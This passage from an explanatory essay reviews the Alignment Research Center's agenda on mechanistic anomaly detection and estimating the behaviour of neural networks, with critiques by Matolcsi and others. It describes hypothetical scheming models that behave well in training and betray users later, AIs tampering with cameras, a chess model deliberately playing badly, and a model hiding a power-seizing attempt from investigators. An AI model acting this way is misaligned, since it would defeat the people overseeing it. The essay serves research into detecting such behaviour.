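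When both sensors fire on an input, each signal is 0.891 above its average, and the product of the two deviations is 0.794. If a shared glider is present, it fully predicts both signals and accounts for all of the product. If it is absent, the prediction for each signal is 0.099 below average, which accounts for 0.099², or about 1% of the product. A detector that looked for inputs where the share accounted for is low would flag the input without a shared glider, even though its sensor readings are the same as usual.

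In ARC's general version, the problem is to determine how much of the gap between a model's output on one input and its average output comes from the normal reasons. An unusual input need not be an anomaly in this sense if the model processes it in the usual way. The toy case is much easier than the real problem because the estimator starts with a variable for the shared glider. In a trained network, someone would have to find the corresponding variable among the weights.

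The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also like to train against such a detector. In the plan it outlines, one program flags catastrophic outputs, and the anomaly detector flags cases where an unusual reason keeps that program from flagging the output. Training would then reduce how often either one flags anything.

#### Tests and doubts

ARC suggested backdoors as a test. A researcher trains a model to behave normally except when a hidden trigger is present, and the detector has to recognise triggered inputs. ARC's early work on the problem focused on cases where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance of the model's output on the training data.

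*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many different detectors based on models' internal features. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The detectors checked whether inputs differed from the training environment, without using an explanation of the kind ARC wants, so the results are evidence about mechanistic anomaly detection in general more than about ARC's version of it.

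David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who also wrote the earlier essay on rare events, doubts that anyone can correctly separate normal reasons for a model's behavior from anomalous ones. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a robber attacks the vault with nanobots and an honest AI fights them off with its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the detector may raise a false alarm. The detector may also miss a real betrayal. If a scheming model always does whatever will gain it power in the long run, it behaves well in training and betrays its users later for the same reason.

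ARC responds to the false alarms by arguing that tampering is fragile. If we remove half of an honest AI's actions, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Removing half of a tampering AI's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi calls this clever but points out that it fails when the robber attacks the cameras too. An honest AI that defended only half of the cameras would also leave them disagreeing, so the test would wrongly flag the AI.

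A more basic difficulty is that nobody has an algorithm. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the hope was that formalising heuristic arguments would lead to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. In June 2026, Winer wrote for ARC that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models get low loss. *MAD Agenda*, an undated post from outside ARC, aims to propose concrete conjectures.

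### Why training breaks the random-weight method

Wu and colleagues' algorithm can drop high-order cumulants because their effects mostly cancel in a random network. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million triples. If the triples' contributions are equal in size and random in sign, the total is typically only about 1,700 times a single contribution. If training gave them all the same sign, the total would be about 2.8 million times a single contribution, and far less alignment than that would be enough to make a dropped cumulant important.

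#### Mechanistic distillation

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a small training problem anyway. They took a random "teacher" network of width 16 and trained a "student" of width 8 to reproduce its outputs. Both had four hidden layers. For teacher output A and student output B, the loss is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

They estimated every term by running covariance propagation (K = 2) on the two networks combined into one larger network that receives two copies of the same input. The estimate is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the student's weights to reduce it. They call this mechanistic distillation. Over 256 steps, the method worked well but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which took about the same amount of computation.

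They suggest two reasons. The algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The mechanistic estimate is also biased, while sampling errors are independent at each step and tend to average out.

The K = 2 rules show how such a bias can arise. Suppose a student neuron learns to copy a first-layer teacher neuron exactly, and its preactivation is standard normal. Both outputs have variance 0.341, so their covariance is also 0.341. The algorithm treats them as two different neurons and keeps only the first term of the covariance series, which gives 0.25. It therefore assigns a variance of 0.18 to the difference between two identical outputs. In a wide random network the missing terms would be tiny, but distillation is meant to make neurons alike.

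#### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

In 2025, Eric Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains the second. They did not expect cumulant propagation to work on these networks, so they wrote the final preactivation as a polynomial in the inputs and computed its cumulants from the polynomial's Hermite coefficients.

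For a single standard normal input z, the first three cumulants of a + bz + c(z² − 1) are a, b² + 2c² and 6b²c + 8c³. With many inputs, the coefficients of each degree form an array, and each cumulant is an infinite sum of products of these arrays. The estimator receives the arrays as advice. Neyman and colleagues believe that a program could learn them alongside gradient descent. The arrays fit within the advice if the hidden layer is wider than the number of samples to be matched.

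They had not finished the remaining step, approximating the infinite sum quickly enough. Brute force works if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For other cases, they were looking for ways to recognise and skip negligible terms. The setting is narrow, and the advice consists of polynomial coefficients instead of a list of correlated neurons.

#### The AlgZoo models

The AlgZoo models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, far fewer than the networks in most experiments, but all their weights are trained. Each model performs a simple task. Hilton focuses on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

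| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The ten-parameter model divides the input plane into a few regions and computes a linear function in each, so ARC could check the regions one by one. ARC could then predict the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise was about 40 bits, plausibly no more than the amount of optimisation that went into the model. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

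The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, which rules out this approach for the 432-parameter model. Researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far while leaving out a recent one. They used this idea to build a more accurate network by hand, with 22 neurons instead of 16. But they couldn't use their understanding to estimate the trained model's accuracy well. Hilton would consider matching sampling on that model a major breakthrough.

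It had still not been achieved when Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, announced a return to the organisation as executive director. A commenter on that post reported calculating the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights, but the code was private and the commenter did not compare the method's error with the compute it used.

### Structured weights and advice from training

To reuse the random-weight method on a trained model, ARC suggests giving the estimator advice that specifies a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. For example, suppose a 256 × 256 weight matrix is the sum of a random matrix and a pattern, where the pattern is the outer product of two lists of 256 numbers. The advice can describe the pattern with 512 numbers, compared with 65,536 for the full matrix, and the estimator can treat what is left after subtracting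 the pattern as random.

ARC has a partial result of this kind for the halfspace problem. In 2025 it believed that, apart from some details, it could handle directions that cluster around a common direction and vary more along it than across it. A trained network could have far more complicated structure. ARC also concedes that describing the weights isn't always enough. If a model begins by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights, the useful structure may be in the result rather than the weights.

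ARC plans to collect the advice during training, in a process it compares to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a rule that updates the advice after each gradient step. Nobody has such a rule yet. If finding the explanation took as much computation as training, the total computation would double, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

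Tracking training can also reveal facts that have no structural explanation. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The finished weights have no structure that explains the high average, but a program that tracked the search could record it.

### Objections to the programme

ARC accepts that obfuscation could make a network's finished weights hopeless to analyse, which is one reason it wants to follow the network through training. This only helps if ARC's methods are applied from the start of training. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company builds its new products on a base model it has already trained, and ARC might have to ask the company to restart training from scratch.

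Nobody has a formula for the distribution of real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples but deriving the model's response to them mechanistically. Samples of real-world data can usually be trusted because nobody has optimised the data to mislead us, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good.

Suppose a computation squares its input, and the inputs are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 1. Averaging the squares of T samples estimates the average output with an expected squared error of 6/T. Using the samples only to estimate the mean, then calculating the average square from it, reduces the error to about 4/T. But the second method assumes we already know the shape of the distribution, and ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

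The deeper problem, according to Matolcsi, is that an estimator has to accept some facts about the training data as given. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and its weights contain no further reason. If the estimator also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, it will miss the deception it should detect. ARC's answer is to separate learning about the environment from analysing the model's computation, but Christiano lists this as a goal not yet achieved.

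ARC expects an explanation to be about as large as the network, so an automatic process would have to find it. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, while Matolcsi puts it at roughly zero.

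Anyone can read the three pairs that explain (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), but no one could make sense of a list of 2.8 million third-order cumulants. ARC intended its explanations for a program that would use them to answer questions, not for people to read. Christiano gives the example of a chess model that deliberately plays badly in certain positions. The estimated chance of winning from those positions would be lower, and one could look for changes to the model that raise it, although the explanation would never produce the sentence "the model is not trying".

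People would still have to choose the questions. They could ask how likely an investigation of some incident is to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should rise if the model began an attempt to seize power. Christiano acknowledges that this question would fail if the model could hide the attempt from the investigators too. Detecting a hidden attempt would require a question about the causes of what the investigators observe, which raises the unsolved problem of the diamond and the cameras again.
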